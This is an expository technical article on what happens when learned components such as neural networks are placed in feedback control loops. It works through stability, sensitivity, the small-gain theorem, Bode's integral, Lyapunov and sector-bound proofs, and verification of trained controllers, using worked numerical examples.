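# What happens when a learned component is added to a feedback control loop

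## Feedback loops, learned components and the three outcomes

A feedback control loop measures a system, compares the measurement with a target, and acts on the difference. Such loops hold rooms at a set temperature, keep aircraft level and match the output of power stations to demand. Engineers traditionally wrote the control rule by hand, but increasingly they fit some part of the loop, called a learned component, to data. Adding a learned component can leave the loop settling where it should, make no measurable difference, or damage the system or its surroundings. The component's accuracy alone does not determine which of these happens, because the loop feeds every error back as an input.

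### A cruise control, part by part

A car's cruise control has the main parts of a feedback control loop. The car is the plant, the physical system under control. The speedometer is the sensor, and the driver sets the target speed. The controller turns the target and measured speeds into a throttle command. A hill or a headwind is a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the speed off target. The plant and controller form a closed loop because the throttle changes the speed, which in turn changes the throttle. In *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook, Åström and Murray (2008) warn that ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning fails for this kind of circular system, so one has to analyse the loop as a whole.

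Their worked example sends a car up a slope of 4 degrees. The controller follows the rule

u(t) = k_p e(t) + k_i ∫ e(τ) dτ,

where u is the throttle command, e is the target speed minus the measured speed, and the two gains are k_p = 0.5 and k_i = 0.1. As the car slows, the first term opens the throttle in proportion to the present error. The second term adds up past error, and it goes on pushing for as long as any error remains. The throttle moves from 0.17 of its range to almost fully open, the speed error stays below 1 m/s, and the car is back at its target after 20 seconds. The controller has no information about the hill except its effect on speed. In a similar simulation, cars of between 1,000 and 3,000 kg all reach a new target speed within about 5 seconds under the same controller. This tolerance of ignorance is the main reason for using feedback, and it also explains why a mediocre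 learned component sometimes does no harm.

A PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller adds a third term, which extrapolates the error a short way ahead. According to Åström and Murray, PID control solves more than 95% of industrial control problems. So the baseline controller, which is the conventional controller that a learned component replaces, adjusts or supplements, usually belongs to the PID family.

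A diagram of the loop tends to leave out delay, which can make the loop oscillate. In a hypothetical room, a thermostat is set to 20°C, and its reading lags two minutes behind the air temperature. The air warms by half a degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. When the room warms past 20°C, the reading takes two more minutes to reach 20°C, so the heater runs until the room is at 21°C. The same lag lets the room cool to 19°C before the heater comes back on. The temperature then swings between 19°C and 21°C indefinitely, completing a cycle every eight minutes. Real thermostats reduce the swing by switching the heater off slightly early.

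### What a loop can do after a push

Suppose a car is going 8 km/h too fast, and a simple controller corrects the speed once a second by c times the error it has just measured. Each error is then (1 − c) times the one before.

| c | Error in km/h, second by second | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | stable, but no return to the target |
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | asymptotically stable |
| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | bounded oscillation |
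| 2.25 | 8, −10, 12.5, −15.6 | divergence |

The rows differ only in the strength of the correction. A larger c means a larger loop gain, the factor by which a signal is multiplied in one trip around the loop.

An operating point is stable if a loop that starts near it stays near it. Formally, for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that every run starting within δ of the point stays within ε of it for all time. Asymptotic stability also requires nearby runs to converge to the point. Both properties are often local, so a loop that recovers from a small push may not recover from a large one. The starting states from which the loop settles to the point make up the point's region of attraction.

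The size of the oscillation at c = 2 depends on the starting error, and any small change in c makes it die out or grow. The thermostat's oscillation is more robust, because the room ends in the same cycle between 19 and 21 degrees whether it starts at 15 or 25. An oscillation that sustains itself at a fixed size like this is called a limit cycle. In *On Governors*, the 1868 paper that began the mathematical study of feedback control, Maxwell sorted the disturbances of a steam-engine speed regulator into four kinds: steadily growing, steadily shrinking, oscillating with growing size, and oscillating with shrinking size. He accepted only the shrinking kinds in a good governor. His list doesn't include limit cycles, which need a nonlinearity, such as a heater that is either fully on or fully off.

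Real disturbances never stop, so no real loop converges exactly. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the version of stability that allows for this, called input-to-state stability:

‖x_k − x̄‖ ≤ β(‖x_0 − x̄‖, k) + γ(largest disturbance so far).

Here x_k is the state at step k and x̄ is the operating point. The β term depends on where the loop started and fades with time. The γ term does not fade, and it grows with the disturbance. The paper counts the error of a learned model as part of the disturbance. This approach is useful for learned components in general, because a bounded error then produces a bounded deviation. But someone has to establish the bound, and it has to hold in the states the loop actually visits.

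### Where a learned component can sit

A learned component can serve as a sensor or state estimator, using raw readings to estimate something that no instrument measures directly. *Offline accuracy is not enough* (2026) describes a neural network that makes estimates from wall sensors to help counteract turbulence in the flow beside the wall. The estimates were accurate offline, but the closed loop became unstable.

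A learned component can also supply the model that a planning controller uses to predict the results of its commands. Designers often keep the physics they trust in this model. *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies* (2026) models the rate of change of the state as a known function plus a learned one, and uses a row of ones and zeros to select which state variables get the learned part. Position, for example, needs no learned part, because its rate of change is velocity by definition.

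A learned component may be the whole controller, mapping measurements directly to commands. This arrangement gives the designer the fewest guarantees to rely on. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees that come with each family of methods. For model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward without a model of the plant, they list "none intrinsic".

A more cautious arrangement keeps the baseline controller running and lets the learned component add a correction to its command. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, retains a conventional controller as a stabilising inner loop and puts a neural network beside it. The network's influence depends on its authority, meaning how far its designers allow it to change the commands. Lippi uses "authority" for a related quantity, how much the plant's state shifts when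 the network's parameters change. The two quantities can differ because a small command can move a light plant a long way.

The learned component can tune the gains of a conventional controller instead of issuing commands itself. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026), for example, learns a PID controller's gains with only three weights. Schoellig and colleagues note that a controller tuned from data in this way inherits the properties of its structure. This offers only limited reassurance, because changing c from 0.5 to 2.25 in the table above made the loop fail even though its structure stayed the same.

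Finally, a learned component can choose the targets. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning in robotics, describes language models that select among a robot's skills, while lower-level controllers compute the commands. In a car, the equivalent would be a learned system that picks the speed for each bend. If it picks a bad speed, even a perfect cruise control will hold the car at that speed.

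### Frozen components and online adaptation

A frozen component's parameters do not change during use, but the component still reacts to new input. As Gao and colleagues point out, new observations can change a robot's next action without changing the model's parameters. In online adaptation, the parameters change while the loop is running.

Many arrangements fall between the two. *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026) simulates a population of neurons that a controller drives with light. One of the controllers it tests keeps its learned model of the dynamics fixed except for a single number, the strength of the light's effect, which it re-estimates after every step from its own prediction errors. *Offline accuracy is not enough* instead retrains in batches. The first network learned from about five thousand cycles of the conventional scheme, and each later network learned from a thousand-cycle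 run that used the previous network.

Engineers retrain a learned component because deploying it changes the data. They often need a baseline controller to hold an unstable plant steady while they collect data, so the training set describes the states the plant reaches under that controller. Once the network's commands enter the loop, the plant goes to other states. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use, and here the component itself causes it. Online adaptation can track the shift, but it creates a second loop, in which the parameters and the plant respond to each other, and this loop can become unstable in its own ways. Lippi addresses this by making the learning much slower than the plant.

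### Settling, no effect and damage

Settling means that after a disturbance the loop returns to an operating point and stays near it, though that point may not be one that anyone wanted.

No effect means that the learned component makes no measurable difference to the loop's behavior. Showing this requires a comparison run with the component switched off. This outcome is probably more common than it sounds, because good baseline controllers compensate for small disturbances. Suppose a learned correction wrongly adds a constant 3% of throttle to the cruise control described above. The integral term falls by the same 3%, and after a brief change in speed the car drives as before. The integral term would also cancel a helpful constant correction.

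Damage means that the loop harms the plant, people or surroundings, whether or not it is unstable. The outcomes can therefore overlap. For example, if a learned speed estimator reads 10 km/h low and the controller brings the estimated speed to 100 km/h, the car travels at 110. The loop has settled and is stable, but the car is breaking the speed limit. Bounded oscillation can also damage machinery, since a shaft that twists back and forth within fixed limits can still crack from fatigue. But a loop that never settles can be safe, as when a room's temperature wanders between 18 and 22 degrees.

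Control theorists therefore define safety separately. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) informally describes safety as requiring that bad things do not happen, and asymptotic stability as an example of a good thing eventually happening. Formally, safety is defined through forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if a loop that starts inside it never leaves, and a loop is safe if it starts in such a set and the whole set is within the permitted limits. Schoellig and colleagues stress that being within the limits at this moment is not enough. For example, a car heading for a wall ten metres away at 100 km/h has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time.

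Stability does not guarantee that a loop stays within its limits. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) observes that an asymptotically stable set is necessarily forward invariant, so stability is a stronger guarantee than invariance for that particular set. But the set is wherever the loop converges, and if it lies outside the limits, as 110 km/h does, stability only keeps the loop there.

### What each kind of evidence can show

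A proof covers every run that meets its assumptions, including untested ones, but those assumptions can be restrictive. The stability theorem in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* applies only near the operating point, to two controllers derived by analysis. The paper uses simulation to study behaviour further away, with 100,000 runs of 200 steps each from random starting points. It counts a run as diverged once any state variable exceeds 1,000 in magnitude.

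Simulation makes it practical to study thousands of failures, but only those that the simulated plant can have. Even if none of those 100,000 runs had diverged, a 95% confidence interval would still allow a divergence rate of about 4 in 100,000, and 200 steps may be too few for a slow divergence to show. Simulations also tend to give little indication of how much damage an error would do. Lippi's simulated plant represents the joint of a wearable robot, and the program stops the joint at 5 radians (about 286 degrees) in either direction, partly to keep the numbers from growing without limit. Rotation that far counts as a large error in the simulation but would severely injure a wearer's knee.

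A hardware test includes real delays, worn parts and unmodelled dynamics, the often fast behaviour that the designer's model leaves out. But engineers run few such tests, choose the conditions, and usually stand ready to stop them. An operating record covers far more hours and ordinary conditions. It often lacks a comparison, because few operators run the old controller alongside the new one, and they tend to install learned components where they already expect them to work.

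An accident report traces a single chain of events to the damage, sometimes second by second, which proves that such a chain is possible. It cannot show how often such accidents happen, because it leaves out the hours when similar systems ran without an accident. If the chain includes a learned component, investigators still have to work out what the same loop would have done without that component before they can conclude that it was the cause.

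## Theory: how gain, delay and position decide what a component's error does

The same 20% error can almost vanish in one part of a loop and pass through whole in another. The calculation is short. Let r be the target, y the output, and d the distance that a disturbance would move the output if there were no feedback. The controller and plant together multiply the error r − y by the loop gain L, so

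y = L(r − y) + d,

and solving for y gives

y = [L / (1 + L)] r + [1 / (1 + L)] d.

The second factor, S = 1/(1 + L), is the sensitivity function. It is the fraction of a disturbance that remains once the loop has responded. With L = 99, a disturbance that would have moved the output by 100 units moves it by 1.

### Where the error enters

Suppose the target is 100, L is 99, and one part of the loop is wrong by 20%.

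| Faulty part | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.0 | – |
| controller or actuator 20% too weak | 98.75 | −0.25% |
| sensor reads 20% low | 123.4 | +25% |
| target set 20% low | 79.2 | −20% |

A weak controller or actuator lowers L from 99 to 79.2, and L/(1 + L) barely changes. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) gives the general rule that, for small changes, the relative change in the loop's response equals S times the relative change in the plant. The rule also covers the controller, because only the product of controller and plant enters L. A sensor that reads low changes the equation to y = 99(r − 0.8y), and the output rises, as it did for the car whose speed estimator read low. More gain doesn't help, because the output approaches 125 as L grows.

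So a learned controller can be mediocre with little consequence, unlike a learned state estimator. Suppressing disturbances also conflicts with rejecting sensor errors. The factor L/(1 + L), written T, is both the fraction of the target that the output achieves and the fraction of any sensor error that reaches the output. Since S + T = 1, a loop that suppresses disturbances well at some frequency has a small S and a T close to 1, so its output follows the sensor's errors at that frequency.

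L is a complex number that varies with frequency and represents both the size and the delay of the returning signal. When the signal returns half a cycle late, L is negative. At L = −0.9, S is 10, so the loop amplifies a disturbance tenfold instead of suppressing it. The reassuring figures in the table therefore apply only to slow errors, where L is large and positive.

### Constant errors and integral action

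High gain shrinks a forward-path error, while integral action can remove a constant one altogether. Åström and Murray give a proof that takes three lines. Suppose the command u and the error e both converge, to u₀ and e₀. Then

u₀ = k_p e₀ + k_i ∫ e(t) dt,

with the integral running over all time. If e₀ were anything but zero, the integral would grow without limit and u₀ could not be finite. So e₀ = 0. The proof does not assume that the plant is linear, or that anyone knows its parameters, which is why the cruise control in the previous section could absorb a wrong 3% of throttle. It does assume that the loop settles, and it concerns only the measured error.

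High gain and integral action are the two main reasons a learned component ends up having no effect, and both depend on the actuator not being at its limit. Åström and Murray simulate a car on a 6-degree hill, which needs nearly all of the engine's torque. The car reaches the hill at 5 seconds and the throttle soon opens fully. A larger command then changes nothing, so the loop is effectively open, but the integral term continues to add up the error. When the car regains its target speed at 25 seconds, the accumulated error is large enough to keep the throttle fully open, and the car overshoots. It settles at 40 seconds. Engineers call this integrator windup. Their usual remedy feeds the difference between the commanded and the applied throttle back into the integral term, which removes the overshoot in this simulation. Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup in PID Control*,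 warn that windup can in severe cases destabilise the loop, and that a controller's other internal states can also become inconsistent with the output of a saturated actuator. A learned component with memory also has internal states, so it may have the same problem.

Saturation can expose a bias that the integral term has been compensating for. Suppose a learned correction wrongly subtracts 30% of full throttle, and the designers add it after limiting the baseline command to 100%. On a level road the car needs 17% throttle, so the baseline controller commands 47%, and the driver would notice nothing even in a year of level driving. On the 6-degree hill the throttle can reach at most 70%, which is too little to hold the car's speed.

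### One correction at several strengths

The rest of the theory is easier to follow in a loop small enough to solve by hand. Take the plant

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k),

where x is the deviation from the operating point at step k. Left alone, the deviation grows by 20% a step. The baseline controller applies u = −0.7x, so each deviation is half the one before. A learned component then adds −θx, where the number θ came from data. The whole loop becomes

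x(k+1) = (0.5 − θ) x(k).

It settles whenever 0.5 − θ lies between −1 and 1, which means −0.5 < θ < 1.5.

| θ | x, step by step | Factor per step | Size of factor if the learned path is one step late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 10, 4.9, 2.40, 1.18 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 10, 2, 0.4, 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 10, −7, 4.9, −3.4 | −0.7 | 1.10 |
| 1.6 | 10, −11, 12.1, −13.3 | −1.1 | 1.26 |

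A correction with the same form and position in the loop can produce all three outcomes, depending on θ. At θ = 0.3 the loop settles faster than the baseline. At θ = 0.01 the change is too small to detect without very clean measurements. At θ = 1.6 each correction overshoots by more than the deviation it was meant to remove, and the oscillation grows until something breaks or saturates. Below θ = −0.5 the loop also fails, but without oscillating, because the learned part cancels too much of the baseline's correction.

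The last column supposes that the learned component needs one step to compute its output. The loop is then

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − θx(k−1).

Substituting x(k) = zᵏ gives z² − 0.5z + θ = 0, and the loop settles only if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. When θ is above 1/16, the roots are a complex pair of size √θ, so the upper limit on θ falls from 1.5 to 1, while the lower limit stays at −0.5.

At θ = 1.2 the delay alone makes a stable loop unstable. Starting from 10, with no earlier deviation, x runs through 5, −9.5, −10.8, 6.0 and 15.9. The delay has a less obvious effect at θ = 0.3, which also matters. Without delay, this correction more than halves the factor per step, but with delay it makes the loop settle more slowly than it would with no correction. In an offline test that compares its outputs with the right answers, the component would get the same score with or without the delay.

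Longer delays shrink the range further. The upper limit on θ is about 0.78 with a delay of two steps and 0.53 with ten, but it never falls below 0.5.

### The small-gain theorem

A learned component usually has more than one parameter θ, and may be a network with millions. Even a very small network is hard to analyse exactly. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) points out that deciding whether a loop with a single neuron settles is in general NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Engineers therefore use cautious tests that need only rough information.

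The best-known result is the small-gain theorem, which uses a component's gain, the largest ratio of output size to input size that it can produce for any input. As Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) state it in *Input–Output Stability*, if two connected components each have a finite gain and the product of the gains is less than one, then the loop also has a finite gain, so bounded disturbances produce bounded responses. The approach goes back to Zames (1966), who looked in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* for conditions on the separate parts of a loop that would work without assuming linearity. Checking that each part is stable is not enough to determine whether the loop is stable, because, as Teel and colleagues note, two stable parts can form an unstable loop, and a stable loop can contain unstable parts.

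To apply the theorem to the example, treat everything except the learned component as one block:

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k),

where w is the learned command. A constant command of 1 moves x to 2, and no command that stays between −1 and 1 can move it further, so this block has a gain of 2. Suppose the learned command never exceeds γ times the largest deviation so far. Then

max|x| ≤ |x(0)| + 2γ max|x|, so max|x| ≤ |x(0)| / (1 − 2γ),

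provided that γ is below 0.5. The same argument with total energy in place of the largest value shows that x dies out. Any learned function with gain below 0.5 therefore leaves this loop stable, whatever its shape.

The bound may still be too loose to guarantee that the loop stays within safe limits. At γ = 0.4, it allows a deviation five times as large as the starting one.

Without delay, the loop is stable for any fixed θ between −0.5 and 1.5, but the small-gain test guarantees stability only between −0.5 and 0.5. This excludes θ = 0.5 itself, the best correction available, which brings x to zero in a single step. The narrower range is safe for every delay, and for every nonlinear function within the same size limit. The upper limit on θ approached 0.5 as the delay grew. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, prove that the condition cannot be loosened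 if only the size of the uncertain part is known, because some component that fails the condition would destabilise the loop. In the example, that component is θ = −0.5, which keeps the deviation constant forever. They also warn that the theorem "can therefore be very conservative" when engineers know more than size, such as how late the component's output can be. In the example, knowing that the learned part always pushes against the deviation would recover most of the lost range. Sector bounds, which the next section covers, use this kind of knowledge.

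Gain also explains why an accurate component can still keep a loop from settling. Suppose the ideal correction is zero and the learned one is −1.6x, limited to 0.1 in either direction. Its error never exceeds 0.1, which might count as excellent in an offline test. Near the operating point, though, the loop still multiplies each deviation by −1.1. Small deviations grow until the correction reaches its limit, and x ends up in a limit cycle, alternating between about 0.067 and −0.067. Tightening the limit to 0.01 makes the oscillation ten times smaller but does not end it, because the slope of the error near the operating point stays the same.

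For this reason, the theory of neural networks in loops concentrates on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a network's output and the change in input that caused it. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) derives a small-gain test from a bound on this constant. The size of the resulting calculation depends on the width of the network's last layer, not on its depth, but the test still needs a tight bound on the constant. In the proof in *Neural-ESO* (2026), a smaller Lipschitz constant lowers the gains that the conventional controller and the state estimator need to keep the loop stable, which is a reason to design the network with a small constant. However, such a network cannot represent a plant that changes steeply.

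Once the slope of the learned error is small enough, accuracy matters again. In the example, a learned error of at most ε with no slope moves x by at most 2ε. *Approximate Feedback Linearization for a Nonlinear Hyperbolic PDE Class* (2026) proves a similar result for a much harder plant, whose state varies along a line as well as over time. If a small-gain condition holds and the state starts close enough to the operating point, it settles into a region whose radius is proportional to the network's approximation error.

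These tests apply to a component at one moment, but its parameters θ may change while the loop runs. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) describes a method that accepts a new version of a controller only if it meets a condition on gain. This is one defence against parameter drift, which the section on components that keep learning discusses.

### Why suppressing one error amplifies another

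Designers might hope that a good enough learned controller could make S small at every frequency. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, found a law that rules this out. For a linear loop whose parts respond less and less at high frequencies, as physical parts do,

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the loop's unstable poles),

where ω is frequency, the integral runs from zero to infinity, and an unstable pole is a rate at which some part of the loop diverges when left alone. If there are no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero. Frequencies where the loop suppresses disturbances (S below 1, negative logarithm) must then balance frequencies where it amplifies them. Halving the disturbances across one band means doubling them across another of equal width, or amplifying them by about 7% across a band ten times as wide.

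In *Respect the Unstable*, the published version of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. The designer can likewise move amplification from one frequency to another but cannot eliminate it. All of it has to fit below a frequency that Stein calls the available bandwidth, because unmodelled dynamics take over above that point. Some theorists replied that the amplification hardly matters, since it can be spread thinly over infinitely many frequencies. Stein answers that this would require the loop to follow its design precisely over that whole range, which no hardware does.

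The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, shows how tight these limits can be. At some speeds it had an unstable pole of 6 rad/s, so without control a small pitching motion would grow about 2.7-fold every sixth of a second. Its actuators could respond accurately up to about 70 rad/s, but the fuselage began to bend at about 40, and the flight computers could not handle much more. With 40 rad/s available, even a controller that suppressed nothing would have to amplify disturbances by a factor of e^(6π/40), or about 1.6. Suppressing slow disturbances, below 3 rad/s, raised the smallest possible factor to about 1.75. That limited the phase margin (the extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable) to at most 35 degrees, but the military specification required 45. Several teams used the best automated design tools of the time to search for a controller that met the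 specification, but none existed, and the aircraft flew under an exemption.

A learning algorithm is a newer automated design tool, and the same law applies to a smooth network with fixed weights near an operating point, where it behaves like a linear gain. Suppressing errors at some frequencies amplifies them at others. Training on a score that mostly counts slow errors would therefore favour suppressing those and amplify errors at frequencies the score barely counts. The damage might first appear as vibration in hardware that was modelled as rigid in the simulator.

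Delay tightens the limit further. Åström gives a lower bound of e^(pτ) on the peak of |S|, where p is the unstable pole and τ is the delay. For balancing a stick upright, his rule of thumb is that the stick must be longer than about 100τ² metres, with τ in seconds. A camera that takes 50 pictures a second adds a delay of 0.02 seconds, which makes the shortest stick about 4 cm. If a vision network needed another 0.05 seconds for each picture, the shortest stick would be about half a metre, roughly the limit Åström calculates for a person. A slower network can therefore make control worse even if its estimates are better.

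### Unstable plants

Stein gives three reasons for treating unstable plants as dangerous. Bode's integral is the first, and the second is that their controllers have to work all the time. Suppose the learned component in the θ example replaces the baseline instead of adding to it, with u = −Kx. The loop then settles only if K is between 0.2 and 2.2. If the component fails and outputs zero (K = 0), the deviation grows by 20% a step. On a plant that settles by itself, the same failure would only reduce performance.

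The third reason is that an actuator with limits can stabilise an unstable plant only locally. Suppose u in the example can't go beyond 1 in either direction. At x = 5 the plant adds 1 per step, which is the most the actuator can remove, so the loop diverges from any larger deviation under every controller. A learned component that pushes the wrong way by up to 0.5, through an actuator of its own, shrinks the region of attraction from |x| < 5 to |x| < 2.5. Tests that start from x = 1 would show only a small offset.

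Limits on an actuator's speed have the same effect as limits on its range. When Stein simulated the X-29 with rate-limited control surfaces, the aircraft responded normally to small commands, apart from some overshoot, but diverged when a command was only slightly larger than the last safe one. Stein attributes the 1989 crash of a prototype Gripen fighter to unstable oscillations involving such limits. At Chernobyl in 1986, the reactor was running at low power, where more steam strengthened the reaction and so produced more steam. The control system drove in the available rods at full speed, but this was too slow. Stein estimates the reactor's unstable pole at 1.5 to 2 rad/s, much slower than the X-29's. None of these loops contained a learned component, but they are relevant because a plant near its limits can tolerate only a small error from one.

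### Growth that the measurements do not show

All the tests so far use a measured signal, but one signal can look good while the loop is unstable, as an example from Åström shows. The plant is 1/(s − 1), which has an unstable pole, and the controller is (s − 1)/s, whose numerator cancels that pole algebraically. When the target changes, the output moves smoothly to the new value, because a change of target does not excite the instability. But if a constant disturbance of size 1 enters at the plant's input, the output error reaches about 74 after five seconds and keeps growing exponentially. Control theorists therefore require internal stability, which Johansson, in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, defines as stability from all inputs to all outputs.

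Even that demand falls short if the list of outputs leaves something out. Consider

x₁(k+1) = 0.5x₁(k)
x₂(k+1) = 1.1x₂(k) + x₁(k),

with a sensor on x₁ only. Let x₁ be the excess humidity in a room, under a controller that halves it every week, and let x₂ be mould inside the wall, which damp air starts and which then spreads by 10% a week without further help. Start with x₁ = 1 and no mould. After 20 weeks the humidity is within a millionth of its target and x₂ is 11. After 50 weeks x₂ is 196. Nothing in the humidity record distinguishes this room from one with dry walls, because x₂ never acts back on x₁. A learned component trained and tested on that record would get full marks, and the loop would count as settling.

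Better control of x₁ does not stop the mould from spreading. If a learned correction made the humidity fall to a fifth of its value each week instead of half, there would eventually be a third less mould at any given date, but it would still spread by 10% a week. Stopping it requires a probe in the wall and a different target. Keeping the room slightly too dry, with x₁ = −0.2x₂, would shrink the mould by 10% a week, but this would count as an error if judged by the humidity sensor alone.

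## Theory: stability proofs for trained networks that no longer change

The small-gain test uses only the size of a learned component's gain. Once a network is frozen, engineers know every weight in it, so they can prove that a loop settles in many cases where the small-gain test is inconclusive. Most of these proofs use the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's idea of finding an energy-like quantity that falls at every step.

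### Lyapunov's conditions

Write the closed loop, network included, as x(k+1) = g(x(k)), with the operating point at x = 0. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function for this loop if

V(0) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other x,

V(g(x)) < V(x) for every other x.

The conditions concern a single step, but they cover runs of any length, so nobody has to simulate the loop.

In the θ example from the previous section, the plant and baseline controller halve the deviation x at each step, and the learned component subtracts a further θx. Take V = x². Its change over one step is

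[(0.5 − θ)² − 1] x²,

which is negative exactly when θ lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The small-gain test stopped at 0.5.

For a fixed θ this only confirms what solving the loop had already shown. The method becomes more useful when the component is nonlinear. Suppose it subtracts some amount w that depends on x in a complicated way. The change in V is then

(0.5x − w)² − x² = (w + 0.5x)(w − 1.5x),

which is negative whenever w lies strictly between −0.5x and 1.5x. On a graph of w against x, the component's curve has to stay between two lines through the origin, with slopes of −0.5 and 1.5. This is called a sector bound. Any continuous curve between the lines leaves the loop settling, however many neurons produce it. So the sector bound recovers the full range for nonlinear components too.

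Often V decreases only near the operating point. Engineers then look for a level ρ such that V decreases everywhere in the set where V is below ρ. A run that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise, so the set belongs to the region of attraction. For example, with θ at 0.3 and the total command limited to 1, the proof covers the whole region of attraction found in the previous section, |x| < 5. With more than one state variable, showing that V decreases throughout a box of permitted states is not enough, because a run can still leave the box. A pendulum can start within its permitted angles and speeds but swing outward fast enough to leave them.

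### Bounding each neuron between two lines

A neural network alternates linear matrix multiplications with nonlinear activation functions. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replace each activation function with a sector bound. The activation function tanh, for example, lies between lines through the origin with slopes 0 and 1. If its input stays between −1 and 1, the lower slope rises to 0.76, and the narrower sector makes a proof easier to find. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) describes how to get such input ranges by assuming limits on the state and passing them through the network layer by layer.

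The next step is to search for a quadratic Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix. Let neuron i have input v_i, output w_i and sector slopes α_i and β_i, with both signals measured from their values at the operating point. The search is for a P and a set of weights λ_i ≥ 0 such that

(change in V) − Σ λ_i (w_i − α_i v_i)(w_i − β_i v_i) < 0

for all x and w that are not both zero. The sector bound makes every product in the sum zero or negative, so the inequality can hold only if the change in V is negative. The left-hand side is quadratic in x and w, and P and the λ_i enter it linearly. Such a condition is called a linear matrix inequality, and standard software solves it reliably. A second inequality keeps the certified region small enough for the assumed input ranges to hold.

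The θ example is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose all that is known about the learned component is that w lies between 0 and x. With P = 1 and λ = 1.1,

(w + 0.5x)(w − 1.5x) − 1.1w(w − x) = −0.75x² + 0.1xw − 0.1w²,

which is negative for every x and w except zero. If the solver finds no P and λ_i, the loop may still settle, because the method considers only quadratic V and allows each neuron to be any curve in its sector.

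Sector bounds cannot describe a delay, because a delayed output can have any ratio to the current input. An integral quadratic constraint instead limits a quadratic expression in the signals, summed over time and usually computed after filtering them. It can express, for example, that a slow signal differs little from its delayed copy. Yin and colleagues use these constraints to cover delays and unmodelled dynamics around a linear plant. Delay matters in the θ example, where θ = 1.2 passes the sector test but a single step of delay makes the loop diverge.

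### Certificates from recorded data

The calculation so far requires the plant's equations. In *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Coulson and Xu (2026) replace them with recorded data from the plant. They assume a linear plant, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), with A and B unknown. Let the columns of X₋ be the recorded states, those of U₋ the commands, and those of X₊ the states one step later, so that X₊ = AX₋ + BU₋. If the recording is varied enough, every pair of state and command is a weighted sum of recorded pairs, and the same weights applied to the recorded next states give the next state. The change in V can then be written without A or B. A plant with n state variables and m commands needs n + m recorded steps, which is only three for a pendulum with one motor.

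Data recorded from a loop in ordinary operation may not be varied enough to identify the plant. If the total command in the θ example is always −x, each deviation is a fifth of the one before. The recording then fits both the true plant, 1.2x + u, and a false one, 0.7x + 0.5u, equally well.

Noise makes the problem harder, because many plants then fit the recording and a single V has to work for all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with linearised equations, controlled by a network with two layers of 32 neurons. Without noise, they certified an area of 1.76, about 3% of the permitted combinations of angle and speed. Measurement errors of at most about 0.0007 reduced the area by about a fifth, to 1.42. Their theorem uses exactly three steps, so a longer recording cannot average the errors out.

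For nonlinear plants, the final check needs more powerful tools. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) derives a neural controller from data for an iron ball that a magnet holds in the air. The proof uses dReal, a program that either proves that no state violates a condition or reports that one might. V decreased over a larger region than the guaranteed one, which is typical of cautious methods.

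### Training a Lyapunov function and checking it

A quadratic V can be a poor fit for a strongly nonlinear loop, so many researchers train a second network to serve as V. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, do this in three phases. They first train the controller to imitate a conventional design for the linearised plant, because training from random weights often fails. They then train V to decrease under that controller, and finally train both networks together. Every ten rounds, they search for states where V rises and add them to the training data. After training, a verifier checks the whole region, and any counterexample it finds is used in another round of training.

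The check has to cover infinitely many states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this. The verifier puts linear upper and lower bounds on every operation in the calculation, combines these into a lower bound for a whole box of states, and splits the box if the bound is too loose to decide. For each state x in the box, it has to prove that either V(x) is at least ρ, or V decreases and the next state is still in the box.

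A cruder version can be worked by hand. At θ = 1.2 each deviation is −0.7 times the one before, so V decreases if x² − 0.49x² is positive. Anyone can see that it is, but bounding the two terms separately takes several steps:

| Range of x | Smallest first term minus largest second term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 − 1.96 = −0.96 | undecided, split |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2.25 − 1.96 = 0.29 | proved |
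| 1 to 1.5 | 1 − 1.10 = −0.10 | undecided, split |
| 1 to 1.25 | 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 | proved |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 1.56 − 1.10 = 0.46 | proved |

α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. But halving every side of a box gives 4 pieces with two state variables and 256 with eight, so the work grows very quickly.

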